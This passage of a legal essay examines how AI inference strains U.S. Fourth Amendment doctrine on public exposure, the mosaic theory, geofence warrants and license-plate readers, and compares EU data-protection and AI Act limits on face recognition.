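The answer could be different if the AI were part of the measuring device. The majority also held that police cannot excuse a search because they had to interpret the result. Scalia observed that through-wall radar does not produce a finished photograph either. If a program turned faint heat readings into a moving picture of someone in the bath, a court would probably treat the sensor and software as one technology. It would then have to decide whether to describe that technology broadly as AI, which a prosecutor would say everyone uses, or narrowly as AI that reconstructs images from heat, which a defense lawyer would say hardly anyone uses. Aviation is a bad precedent for the defense, because the Court counted the public's flights even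 though people flew to travel, not to look into backyards.

Police can also use an inference that needs no warrant to support an application for one. To issue a warrant, a magistrate must find a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence. When what the police are looking for is rare, most of the houses flagged by a model with 95% accuracy may not contain it. A magistrate who hears only the accuracy figure can't know this, and may think the flag shows much more than a fair probability.

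### Property instead of expectations

Gorsuch agreed in *Chatrie* that the police had conducted a search, but he would have dropped the *Katz* test. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and at the time it was written, "effects" meant more or less any personal property. He would therefore ask whether what the police examined was one of the person's papers or effects, and whether they searched it in the ordinary sense of looking through it to find something.

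He found that Chatrie's location history was his property. Google's terms described it as the user's information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. Virginia law lists computer data as a form of property, and many other states have similar laws. In his view, Chatrie still owned the data even though Google stored it and could use it for some purposes, just as a driver who hands the keys to a valet still owns the car. The majority replied that property law often informs what people can reasonably expect but does not control it.

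This approach depends much less than *Katz* does on how easily information can be obtained. Reading someone's diary is a search whether it takes a detective a week or a language model a second, and it remains one even if everybody owns a machine that reads diaries. The same seems true of scanning a house. Gorsuch cites *Kyllo* as an example of a search from outside, and his definition doesn't depend on how many people own thermal imagers. But the definition may be too broad. An officer who looks over the front of a house for signs of a burglary is also looking to find something, and the Court has long held that this is not a search.

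A property-based approach also has weaknesses. Gorsuch relied partly on Google's terms of service, which the company can rewrite. If Google changed them to give itself ownership of location records and stop users from deleting them, users' claim to own the records would be weaker, and few users would read the change. State legislatures could prevent this by making the data the user's property regardless of the contract.

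Alito's objection is harder to answer. Even if Chatrie owned the files, Alito wrote, he did not own the historical facts about where he had been. Police received only a spreadsheet that Google had made from the files. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, Alito argued, police could still have asked the proofreader whether he was at the credit union that day. Gorsuch would answer that making Google look through the files was itself a search, but this works only if the facts came from something the person owned.

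In the example of the AI assistant, the electricity readings belong to the utility, the footage belongs to the neighbor, and the homeowner had published the posts. None of these is clearly his property, so a property test would let police infer whatever they liked from them, no matter how easy or hard the inference was. He would have a stronger claim to his own conversations with an assistant if he could read, export and delete them, as Chatrie could with his location history. A profile that the company inferred from those conversations and never showed him would be much harder to claim as his.

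## Exemptions for what is visible or available in public

The homeowner in the last example had little claim to privacy in his own posts, because he had published them. American law treats most of what people show in public the same way, whether the observer is a police officer, a neighbor or a company. European law makes more exceptions to this rule.

### Cars, backyards and greenhouses

The leading case on public movements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs, so they hid a beeper in a five-gallon drum of chloroform and followed the car carrying it into Wisconsin. When the driver began evasive maneuvers, the officers stopped following by sight, and then they lost the signal. About an hour later, a monitoring device in a helicopter picked it up again, coming from Knotts's secluded cabin.

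The Court found no search, because a driver on public roads shows "anyone who wanted to look" where he is going and so cannot reasonably expect to keep his route private. The officers had lost sight of the car, but the Court thought this made no difference because a police car could have followed it all the way. The Court considered what officers could have seen instead of what they did see, so it treated observation that takes little effort the same as observation that takes a lot.

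Knotts objected that this reasoning would permit "twenty-four hour surveillance of any citizen of this country" without a judge's knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that there was little sign of abuse, and that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, there would be time to decide whether "different constitutional principles may be applicable". The justices accepted a broad rule partly because nobody was yet doing the worst of what it allowed. The Court eventually returned to the question, and in *Chatrie* it accepted that prolonged tracking of a car can be a search even though every movement happens in public, given how expensive such tracking used to be. License-plate readers now raise the same problem.

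In the aerial cases, the Court considered how other people used the airspace. *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the case behind the "general public use" condition in *Kyllo*, involved a backyard with a six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner one. The fences did not help the owner because anyone who glanced down from a passing aircraft could have seen the marijuana.

Three years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer circled a greenhouse in a helicopter at 400 feet and looked in where two roof panels were missing. Four justices relied mainly on the flight being lawful, which meant any member of the public could have made it. Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, thought air-safety regulations were a poor measure of privacy. She asked whether the public flew at that height often enough to make Riley's expectation of privacy unreasonable, and ruled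 against him because he had offered no evidence that it didn't. Justice Brennan, dissenting, agreed that this was the right question but thought such flights were rare. He also pointed out that the officer's view depended on a very expensive machine that few citizens could use.

O'Connor's test is a cost-dependent standard, and it supports premise 3. She suggested that flights below 400 feet might be rare enough for surveillance from there to count as a search. American rules now generally keep small drones below 400 feet, and a drone with a camera costs a few hundred dollars. If enough hobbyists fly them over the suburbs, homeowners could lose that protection. O'Connor and Brennan agreed that frequent police flights cannot prove that the public flies at that height, but this safeguard does not cover flights by private citizens.

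### Seen, but not recognized

Justice Powell's dissent in *Ciraolo* (reprinted by FindLaw) identified an unstated assumption in the majority's opinion. Air travelers get a "fleeting, anonymous, and nondiscriminating glimpse" of the ground, Powell wrote, and are very unlikely to connect what they see with particular people. Similarly, most strangers on a city street saw a face without knowing whose it was, kept no record of it, and could not link it to a home address. This made it fairly harmless for the law to treat public places as open to every observer. Face recognition removes this assumption, which held for most people in most crowds, though never for celebrities or in villages where everybody knew everybody.

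Between October 2025 and March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police piloted live face recognition on a busy shopping street in Croydon, using cameras on lampposts. They ran 24 operations and made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes, according to Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026). The cameras scanned 470,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. These figures imply about 100 hours of operation and one arrest for roughly every 2,700 faces. They also imply that the cameras scanned 78 faces a minute, more than any officer standing on the pavement could compare with a list of wanted people.

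The cameras also took less work than the force's earlier method. Officers previously had to sit in a van with the equipment, but in Croydon they could monitor the feeds remotely, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*.

Mistakes were rare, unlike those of the 95% classifier described earlier. The police recorded one false alert in Croydon. Across London, the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives a false-alert rate of 0.0003% for more than three million faces, or about ten people. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, an imbalance that the police called statistically insignificant. Its significance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40%, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 80 tries, compared with about once in six if it was 60%.

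Anyone on the watchlist who is visible on that street is now identified. Everyone else stays anonymous because the police delete faces that don't match the list. A passerby's anonymity used to depend on how many faces a constable could remember, but it now depends on the length of the watchlist and the deletion policy. The police could lengthen the list or keep the images without installing new cameras, though British data-protection law would limit how far they could go.

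Private individuals can identify strangers too. In 2024, two Harvard students combined Meta's camera glasses with PimEyes, a search engine for faces, and public databases. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) recounts how the students found the names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses of people they passed, and confirmed some of the details by talking to them. The glasses cost around $250, and Meta's manufacturing partner reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025.

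The students had to assemble these tools themselves, but Meta has come close to building recognition in. In June 2026, Mehrotra and Cameron (2026), in *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta's smart glasses contain code*, reported that the companion app contained a face-recognition feature called NameTag. A security researcher got it to run on a test photo, as described by Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*. The software found the face, converted it into a list of 2,048 numbers, and compared the list with others stored on the phone. It scored each pair by cosine similarity,

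cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two lists. The score approaches 1 when they point in nearly the same direction, which suggests that both photos show the same person. On a match, the phone displayed "Person Recognized". Buchodi found no sign that the feature was active for ordinary users. Meta removed the code a day after the press report, by which time the app was on some 50 million phones, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The episode is therefore evidence of what a cheap consumer device can do, and not of a service that people already use.

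American police who recognize a face this way can cite Supreme Court precedent. In 1973, the Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". A prosecutor could add, following O'Connor, that millions of people own glasses that could do the same. The defense would reply that although a face in the street is public, the person's name and address are not, and that under *Chatrie*, protection does not depend on how many people use a product. The defense has the better argument when police follow one person from camera to camera, because the location cases support it, but a single match on one corner is much closer to *Knotts*.

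### Watching as a private wrong

American tort law, which lets people sue each other for intrusion, has its own rule for public places. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, states that there is no liability for watching or photographing someone on a public highway.

The best-known exception comes from *Nader v. General Motors* (1970). Ralph Nader, who had written a book attacking the safety of American cars, alleged that the company's agents had questioned his acquaintances, tapped his phone and followed him in public. New York's highest court, applying the law of the District of Columbia, let the case go forward. It held that merely observing Nader in public did not invade his privacy, but that "overzealous" surveillance could. One agent had allegedly followed him into a bank and come close enough to see which bills he was withdrawing. The judges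 wrote that Nader's presence in the bank gave nobody the right to find out how much money he took out.

This exception gives little protection against inference. Suppose a man complains online every week about the parking outside a dialysis center and also posts low-salt recipes, and a language model infers that he has kidney disease. He could argue, as in the bank example, that he revealed where he parks but not his diagnosis. But *Nader* also requires unreasonably intrusive conduct, and nobody has followed him or leaned over his shoulder. The court rejected Nader's complaint about the interviews for a similar reason, since his acquaintances already knew what they told the agents. In 1970, someone usually had to behave badly to learn a stranger's secrets, so a rule against bad behavior also protected the secrets, but a model can now infer them without anyone going near the person.

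### Data that people have made public

California's consumer privacy law excludes "publicly available" information from the personal information it protects. The exclusion covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media. Virginia, Colorado and other states have similar exclusions. California's exclusion does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge, so a shop can't treat a secretly made faceprint as public even if the customer's face was visible.

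The phrase "reasonably believes" made more sense when a person chose each record. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images used to train AI models. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed résumés. They also estimated that the collection's face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces. In an older collection of the same kind, someone found their own leaked medical records, and one of its developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Nobody checks whether each of 12.8 billion images became public lawfully, so a developer's belief about any one of them is closer to an assumption. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to narrow the exemption.

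The underlying problem may, however, be the overlap between privacy and copyright law rather than the low cost of collecting data. Solow-Niederman (2026) argues in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* that this overlap lets companies switch between the two bodies of law. OpenAI, for example, has argued that its training data was public enough to use freely, but has refused to disclose the same data on the grounds that it was confidential. If Solow-Niederman is right, slower technological progress would give legislators more time but would not stop companies from exploiting the overlap.

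California exempts the posts behind the dialysis inference, but the state's authorities have said that businesses must disclose inferences about an identified consumer even when they drew them from public information, according to a legal analysis published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Disclosure helps the man only if he knows which company to ask. The requirement doesn't forbid the inference, and his right to deletion covers only what the business collected from him.

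Colorado goes further with sensitive inferences. According to the IAPP, a company that infers someone's religion from a visit to a mosque must delete the inference within hours unless it has explicit consent. But the rule applies to inferences from "personal data", which the statute defines to exclude publicly available information. A company that used only public posts could argue that the rule did not apply.

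In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers public information like any other. Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters unless an exception applies, and Article 9(2)(e) makes one for data that the person has "manifestly made public". The exception lifts only the Article 9 prohibition, so a company still needs a legal basis for using the data and must respect the person's other rights.

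The EU's Court of Justice read the exception narrowly in 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. He had mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion. The court accepted that he might have made that fact public, but held that this did not allow Facebook's owner to target advertisements at him using other data about his sexual orientation gathered outside the platform.

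European regulators also treat a predicted illness as health data. The man outside the dialysis center made his parking complaints public, but not his kidney disease, so a company would probably need his explicit consent or another exception. This should hold even if the illness is obvious to anyone with a good language model, because the exception for public data depends on what the man chose to publish. Of the rules about public material discussed here, this one fits premise 3 least well.

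### Bans on particular uses of face recognition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies whether or not a face was visible in public, and it has no exception for police or for photos that people posted themselves.

Article 5 also bars police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

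- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

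These conditions would rule out some of the cameras' use in Croydon. According to the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, the people arrested there included some wanted for burglary, which is not on the Act's list, although rape and armed robbery are. The ban would still apply if every shopper owned recognition glasses, because it does not depend on how common or cheap the technology is.

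But a ban on a specific practice does not cover similar ones. The real-time ban applies only to law enforcement, so it does not cover a private person wearing the glasses, whose concern would be the GDPR instead. The scraping ban is aimed at databases like the one the Harvard students needed, but a company that matched faces only against its own users' profile photos might avoid it. Police may also search recorded footage later under looser conditions, although the Act counts short delays as real time so that police can't evade the ban by waiting briefly. Neither ban covers identification without biometrics, such as an AI system working out who someone is from a club badge, a bus stop and a public team list.

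## The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory holds that many police observations can together amount to a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if anyone in the street could lawfully have made each of them. The reasoning is that combined facts can reveal what no single fact does. For example, someone who combines a club badge, a bus stop and a public team list can learn a person's name. Judges who accept the theory can restrain the easy compilation of observations and still let an officer glance at a passing car. How AI affects that protection depends on whether judges measure how much data police collect or how much police can learn from it.

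### From *Maynard* to *Carpenter*

The theory entered Fourth Amendment law through the appeal of Antoine Jones, whose Jeep the FBI had tracked for 28 days. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), named after a co-defendant, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the tracking was a search. The government relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case, but the judges answered that Jones had not exposed his movements over the whole month to anybody, since the chance that one stranger would see them all was practically zero. They added that a series of trips reveals more than each trip does separately. An observer learns little from a woman's single visit to a gynecologist, but can guess a good deal if she goes to a baby-supply store a few weeks later. The judges took the word "mosaic" from national-security cases, in which the government had argued for withholding harmless-looking documents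 because a foreign intelligence service might piece them together.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*, the majority relied on the agents' trespass against the Jeep. The theory survived in two concurring opinions, which five justices wrote or joined. Justice Alito accepted that brief tracking on public streets is not a search, but thought that four weeks was surely too long. Justice Sotomayor focused less on duration than on what police can find out. She asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that lets it work out their politics, religion and sexual habits more or less at will. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that nobody had explained why four weeks was too long.

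In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court accepted the theory. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had ordered a wireless carrier, without a warrant, to hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The records located the phone an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy "in the whole of their physical movements".

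The Supreme Court later recounted that its decision in *Carpenter* relied partly on Alito's point that long pursuits were expensive, which had led society to expect that police would not catalog everyone's travels. The Court thus accepted premise 1 and used it to strengthen the legal protection. It also rejected the argument that the tower records were too imprecise to count because police had to infer Carpenter's location from them. But it left open whether police could freely obtain records for some period shorter than a week.

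### Which observations belong together

Orin Kerr criticized the theory soon after *Jones*, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts had previously asked whether each step of an investigation was a search by itself, so ten lawful steps made a lawful investigation. Under the mosaic theory, a judge has to consider the steps together, and Kerr argued that judges have no principled way to decide which steps to group.

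Suppose detectives suspect a pharmacist of selling pills. They follow her car for two days, obtain three days of toll records, and point a camera at her front door for a weekend. A judge has to decide which of these tools count, given that police have always been free to follow people by eye. The judge also has to decide how long is too long, and whether two days of tailing and three days of toll records make five days of surveillance. If the detectives stop for a month and start again, the judge needs a rule for whether the earlier days still count, and another for whether to include days when an FBI team was watching her for its own reasons. Kerr doubted that courts could answer such questions consistently, and thought they should keep to the step-by-step method and leave legislatures to regulate the rest.

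In 2015, Kugler and Strahilevitz, who also studied reactions to *Riley*, reported a survey of a representative sample of Americans about location tracking of various lengths. The length made hardly any difference to whether people thought the tracking violated their expectations. If a reasonable expectation is one that people actually hold, the survey gives little support to Alito's line between a short trip and four weeks. However, people may give the same answer for a day and a month because they already object to the day. On the normative reading, the length can still matter because a month of tracking exposes more than a day of it does, even if survey respondents give the difference little weight.

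### Counting data points, or what they reveal

A judge applying the mosaic theory can use a quantity test, which considers how much data police collected, in days or data points, or an inference test, which considers what police can work out from that data. When analysts had to read everything themselves, the two tests usually gave similar results, because police needed a lot of data to learn much. Better inference lets police learn more from less data, so the tests are more likely to give different results.

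Suppose police want to know whether a driver attends an opioid clinic, as 1% of drivers in the town do. They have a few records of where and when the car passed a camera. The odds that the driver is a patient are then

(1/99) × rⁿ,

where n is the number of sightings and r is how many times likelier a patient is than another driver to produce each one. An officer with pins on a map notices only that the car passed near the clinic, which patients do twice as often as other people, so r is 2. An AI system also compares the time and direction of travel with the clinic's dosing hours, the opening hours of nearby shops and the usual traffic. It finds a pattern that is ten times as common among patients, so r is 10.

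| Sightings | Officer with a map | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 91% |
| 5 | 24% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The AI system learns as much from three sightings as the officer learns from ten. (The formula treats each sighting as independent evidence, which makes both columns too optimistic. A baker who works next door to the clinic and starts at five every morning would produce the same misleading pattern each time.)

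Suppose that, when officers used maps, a court had ruled that police need a warrant for seven or more sightings. Five sightings gave police a 24% suspicion then. With AI, the same five give them near certainty, and they still need no warrant. The driver has lost protection because the threshold stayed at seven while each sighting became more revealing, whereas premise 3 describes a legal test that changes with the technology.

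Suppose instead that the court required a warrant once the data would let police infer a private fact with 90% confidence. Officers with maps would need a warrant at the tenth sighting, and officers with AI would need one at the third. This test depends on what is currently feasible, as premise 3 says, but it protects people more as police become able to infer more. So if judges measure a mosaic by what police can infer from it, it does not follow that the test "gives way".

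The inference test has its own problems. An officer has to know before running a query whether it needs a warrant, and the Supreme Court has long held that what a search turns up cannot make it lawful or unlawful. A judge would therefore have to consider what that kind of data can generally reveal, and with whose tools, since a village police force may have nothing better than the map while a federal agency has the best model available. The judge would also have to recognize bad inferences, because a court might believe a vendor's claim that its software detects depression from driving habits and so overestimate what the data reveals.

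Taken far enough, the test also threatens the public-exposure rule. If a model could infer the clinic from one photograph of a car, taking that photograph would be a search, and it is hard to see why an officer's glance at the same car would not be one too. Courts would need a reason to treat the glance differently, such as that the officer keeps no record of most cars and cannot search for them later.

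*When Enough Is Enough* (2014), by Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, tried to answer Scalia's objection by using machine learning to find the threshold. A researcher trains a program on more and more of people's phone data and plots how accurately it guesses something about them. If accuracy jumps after a certain amount of data, a court has a reason to draw the line there. The paper cited a 2012 study in which a program became much better at identifying someone's partner after five days of data. Its accuracy at identifying ethnicity stayed flat for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks.

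This explains why duration can matter, but it doesn't establish a single cutoff. A court concerned with relationships would set the limit at five days, while one concerned with ethnicity might allow months. The curves also show only how programs performed in 2012. If courts had the experiment repeated with better models, the permitted period would presumably shrink. If they instead fixed the limit at five days, they would turn an inference test into a quantity test, and drivers would lose protection, as in the clinic example.

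### *Chatrie* and the two-hour search

The robber in *Chatrie* took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage showed him coming from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, and police learned little else. They applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were inside a boundary on a map around a given time. Google could comply because its Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

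The warrant set out three steps.

1. Google supplied location data, without names, for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It found 19.
2. Officers picked nine of these, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle.
3. Officers picked three of the nine, and Google identified their owners.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

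Six justices agreed that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them, and Justice Gorsuch reached the same result through property law. Kagan found Google's records more revealing than those in *Carpenter*. They were far more precise and typically contained 720 readings a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. But police had obtained only two hours of Google's records, or about 60 readings at the usual rate, while a week of Carpenter's records would have contained about 700.

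The government therefore asked for an exemption for short periods. It argued that two hours of someone's movements disclose little about their life, since a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit. Kagan answered that people want to keep some individual trips private, such as visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a motel that rents by the hour. Police who can choose the place and time can also find out who attended a gun show or a political rally.

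She also denied that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far". The agents in *Katz* recorded just 18 minutes of conversation, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house. The two hours also came from a database that held everything. Police chose them with hindsight, so the short period was convenient for them and did little to limit their power.

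Kagan supported this with puzzles like Kerr's. If six hours were free, she asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Could state and federal investigators each have their own six hours? Kerr had used such questions to argue that courts should stop adding observations together. Kagan instead used them to argue that obtaining even a small amount of phone-location data is a search, which also means judges no longer have to count hours.

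*Chatrie* drops the quantity test for phone-location records that police demand from a company. Nothing in its reasoning would exempt a request for ten minutes of records, although police can still act without a warrant in an emergency. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removed its time limit. The change matters a great deal for AI because, under a weekly limit, better inference would have let police learn more and more from six days of records obtained without a warrant. Police now generally need a warrant to get even a small amount of this data for a model to analyze.

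But courts face the question of quantity again when they consider the database. Two hours were enough because police could have examined everything, "in both public and private places". With any new kind of database, a judge has to decide whether it is comprehensive enough for the same reasoning to apply, which may require counting cameras, readings or miles of road.

Alito's dissent, which Thomas and Barrett joined in part, would have kept the distinctions that *Carpenter* drew. It argued that two hours of data differed from a week's, that the circle centered on a credit union, where customers are in public, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. The majority answered the point about place by noting that the circle also included the church, and that the data from the second step showed some people going to homes, a school and a hospital. In a separate dissent, Barrett wrote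 that she did not object to *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

Alito also complained that, after *Chatrie*, all that matters is whether a technology lets police get location information easily when they could not have done so in "an earlier age". The standard he describes protects privacy more as surveillance becomes easier, much like Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb.

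The Court left the validity of this warrant to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, which must determine whether police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant described the search precisely enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have found the second and third steps unlawful because officers chose the phones without going back to a judge. The officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

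Google's change of practice does not make the ruling obsolete, because other companies also collect customers' precise locations. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, which does so through its apps. Just Security lists other open questions, including the legality of demands for every phone that connected to a certain tower and for everyone who searched for a certain phrase.

The ruling also doesn't address locations that police infer from other records. Suppose detectives request nothing from Google and instead obtain a month of someone's card payments from a bank. Each payment record lists a shop, a date and often a time. A model given the shops' addresses and data on local roads could turn the list into a rough map of the person's movements that month. Alito pointed out that card payments can be as revealing as phone records, and that the Court has not overruled its 1970s decision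 that bank records are unprotected. Police need a warrant for this map if *Chatrie* covers any data from which they can reconstruct someone's movements, but not if it covers only records of a phone's location. The majority refers to "cell phone" location information, which fits the narrower reading, but its reasons would support the broader one.

### License-plate readers

A license-plate reader photographs passing vehicles and stores the time and place, so that police can later look up where a car has been. It records vehicles only on public roads, and only where there is a camera. If the mosaic theory applies to anything besides phone tracking, plate readers are an obvious candidate. Most of the recent cases involve Flock Safety, a company whose software uses AI to read the plates. It also records a vehicle's make, color and distinctive features, such as roof racks and bumper stickers,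 so an officer can search for a car without knowing its plate number.

Before *Chatrie*, nearly every court that considered the question found no search, and many of the judges counted the camera hits in deciding. In *United States v. Martin*, a federal judge in Virginia held that three photographs in 30 days did not amount to tracking, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* (2024). In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "close and difficult" and compared the number of hits with those in earlier cases. The blog post *N.D.Ohio* reproduces the judge's list, which includes cases with two images, about two dozen over ten weeks, and 106 over four and a half months. The judge thought the evidence in *Sturdivant* went well beyond most of these and warned that police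 who gather so much without a warrant risk having it excluded, but let the prosecution use it.

The fullest treatment of the mosaic theory is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia decided in January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two drivers who were not suspected of anything, sued over Norfolk's 176 Flock cameras. Police had placed the cameras in 75 clusters across the city's 66 square miles, mostly at busy intersections and highway ramps. During a test period of four and a half months, the cameras photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. Police keep the data for 21 days, and in an average period of that length, the system matched each car's full plate two or three times a day.

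The judge compared the photographs of the plaintiffs' cars with the 101 location readings a day in Carpenter and found that the cell tower records were 30 to 50 times as frequent. On days when the cameras caught one of the cars more than once, successive photographs were on average about three miles and 45 minutes apart. The plaintiffs were among the 5% of drivers whom the system photographed most, so it recorded even less about nearly everyone else. The judge accepted that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but held that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". The result might change if the city put a camera on every corner.

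The plaintiffs also had an argument for the inference test. Their experts showed that plate-reader data can help reconstruct the route a driver probably took. The plaintiffs also relied on a 2021 Fourth Circuit decision on an aerial photography program in Baltimore. A contractor's planes had photographed roughly 90% of the city for about twelve hours a day, and the police kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, so officers needed other information to identify them. The court still held that looking at the images was a search, because they enabled deductions from the whole of a person's movements.

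The Norfolk judge rejected this argument. The Baltimore planes had recorded the whole journey, and police only had to add a name. But the Norfolk cameras recorded only a few points, and filling in the rest with traffic models was "starkly different" from having watched the driver. If detectives learned the rest by tailing someone, interviewing neighbors and collecting doorbell footage, those techniques, not the cameras, revealed the person's life.

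The judge gave two reasons for this, and AI would affect them differently. The first is that the more police work it takes to fill the gaps, the less the cameras can be said to have captured. A system that combined plate hits with doorbell footage and a traffic model could do much of that work in seconds, so a judge who relied on this reason might find that using the same 176 cameras is a search. The second is that the Fourth Amendment question concerns what the challenged technology records by itself. On that view, using the cameras becomes a search only when the city installs more of them, however well software fills the gaps. This leads to a quantity test, under which drivers would lose protection as inference improves.

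AI inference also limits the value of deleting data. A new state law had reduced the time that Norfolk's police keep most plate records from 30 days to 21, and the judge treated the law's restrictions as some evidence of what the public finds acceptable. In the clinic example, a similar reduction from ten sightings to seven would make little difference to an AI system that needs only three.

The Institute for Justice, a legal group representing the plaintiffs, planned to appeal, according to Ban the Cams' *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city* (2026). No Fourth Circuit decision had been reported by early December 2026.

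Judge Sara Hill reached the opposite result in Oklahoma on October 1. A Tulsa County sheriff's deputy had noticed a car with a California plate on the highway and looked up the plate in Flock's database. Reason recounts that he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although the plate was all he knew about the car. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the database returned a month of locations, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill excluded the evidence from the drug case against the driver, Melisa Kyle. She wrote that people might expect a friend to mention seeing their car near a shop last week, but not that a stranger has kept a log of their car for 30 days.

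Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly. Smalley calls the ruling one of the first of its kind, while the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) calls it the first in the country against a Flock search. The ruling does not bind other judges.

The number of data points does not explain these results.

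| Case | Records | Data points | Period | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell towers | about 700 | 7 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google location history | about 60 | 2 hours | Yes |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma (2026) | Plate readers | more than 50 | 1 month | Yes |
| *Schmidt*, Norfolk (2026) | Plate readers | 42 to 63 | 21 days | No |
| *Bowers*, Pennsylvania (2021) | Plate readers | 106 | 4.5 months | No |
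| *Martin*, Virginia (2024) | Plate readers | 3 | 30 days | No |

(The figures for *Carpenter*, *Chatrie* and *Schmidt* multiply the average rate by the period.) Kyle's car appeared in the database about as often as the Norfolk plaintiffs' cars did, and half as often as the one in *Bowers*. Readings per day would sort the cases except for *Kyle*, where the rate was under two a day. But the sightings in *Kyle* traced a journey across several states, and a deputy had looked them up for no good reason, while the Norfolk police had never searched for either plaintiff. *Chatrie* was also decided between the Norfolk case and *Kyle*. If taking a small extract from a large database is a search, Hill had less reason to care that fifty sightings leave most of a month unrecorded.

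But *Chatrie* also helps the other side. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper followed a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices with its owner. *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology* (Goldsticker, 2026), by Flock's head of litigation, makes this argument for the company. The distinction is real, although five justices in *Jones* thought that long-term tracking of a car on public roads was a search.

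In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill. The defendant, whom prosecutors accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had asked him to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis relied on the rule from *Knotts* and found that the system provides only snapshots of a car when it passes a camera. Hill had warned that the network might grow to resemble a fleet of drones hovering over a city. Lewis replied that a court "must rule on the facts as they are", as the judge in *Martin* had put it two years earlier.

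That principle fits badly with *Kyllo*, the thermal-imaging case, in which the Supreme Court told courts to take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development, and with *Carpenter*, which repeated that instruction. A judge can reasonably decline to guess how many cameras Flock will install. But a judge doesn't have to guess about the future to consider software that can infer a route or a habit from scattered sightings, because the plaintiffs' experts had already demonstrated the basic technique in Norfolk.

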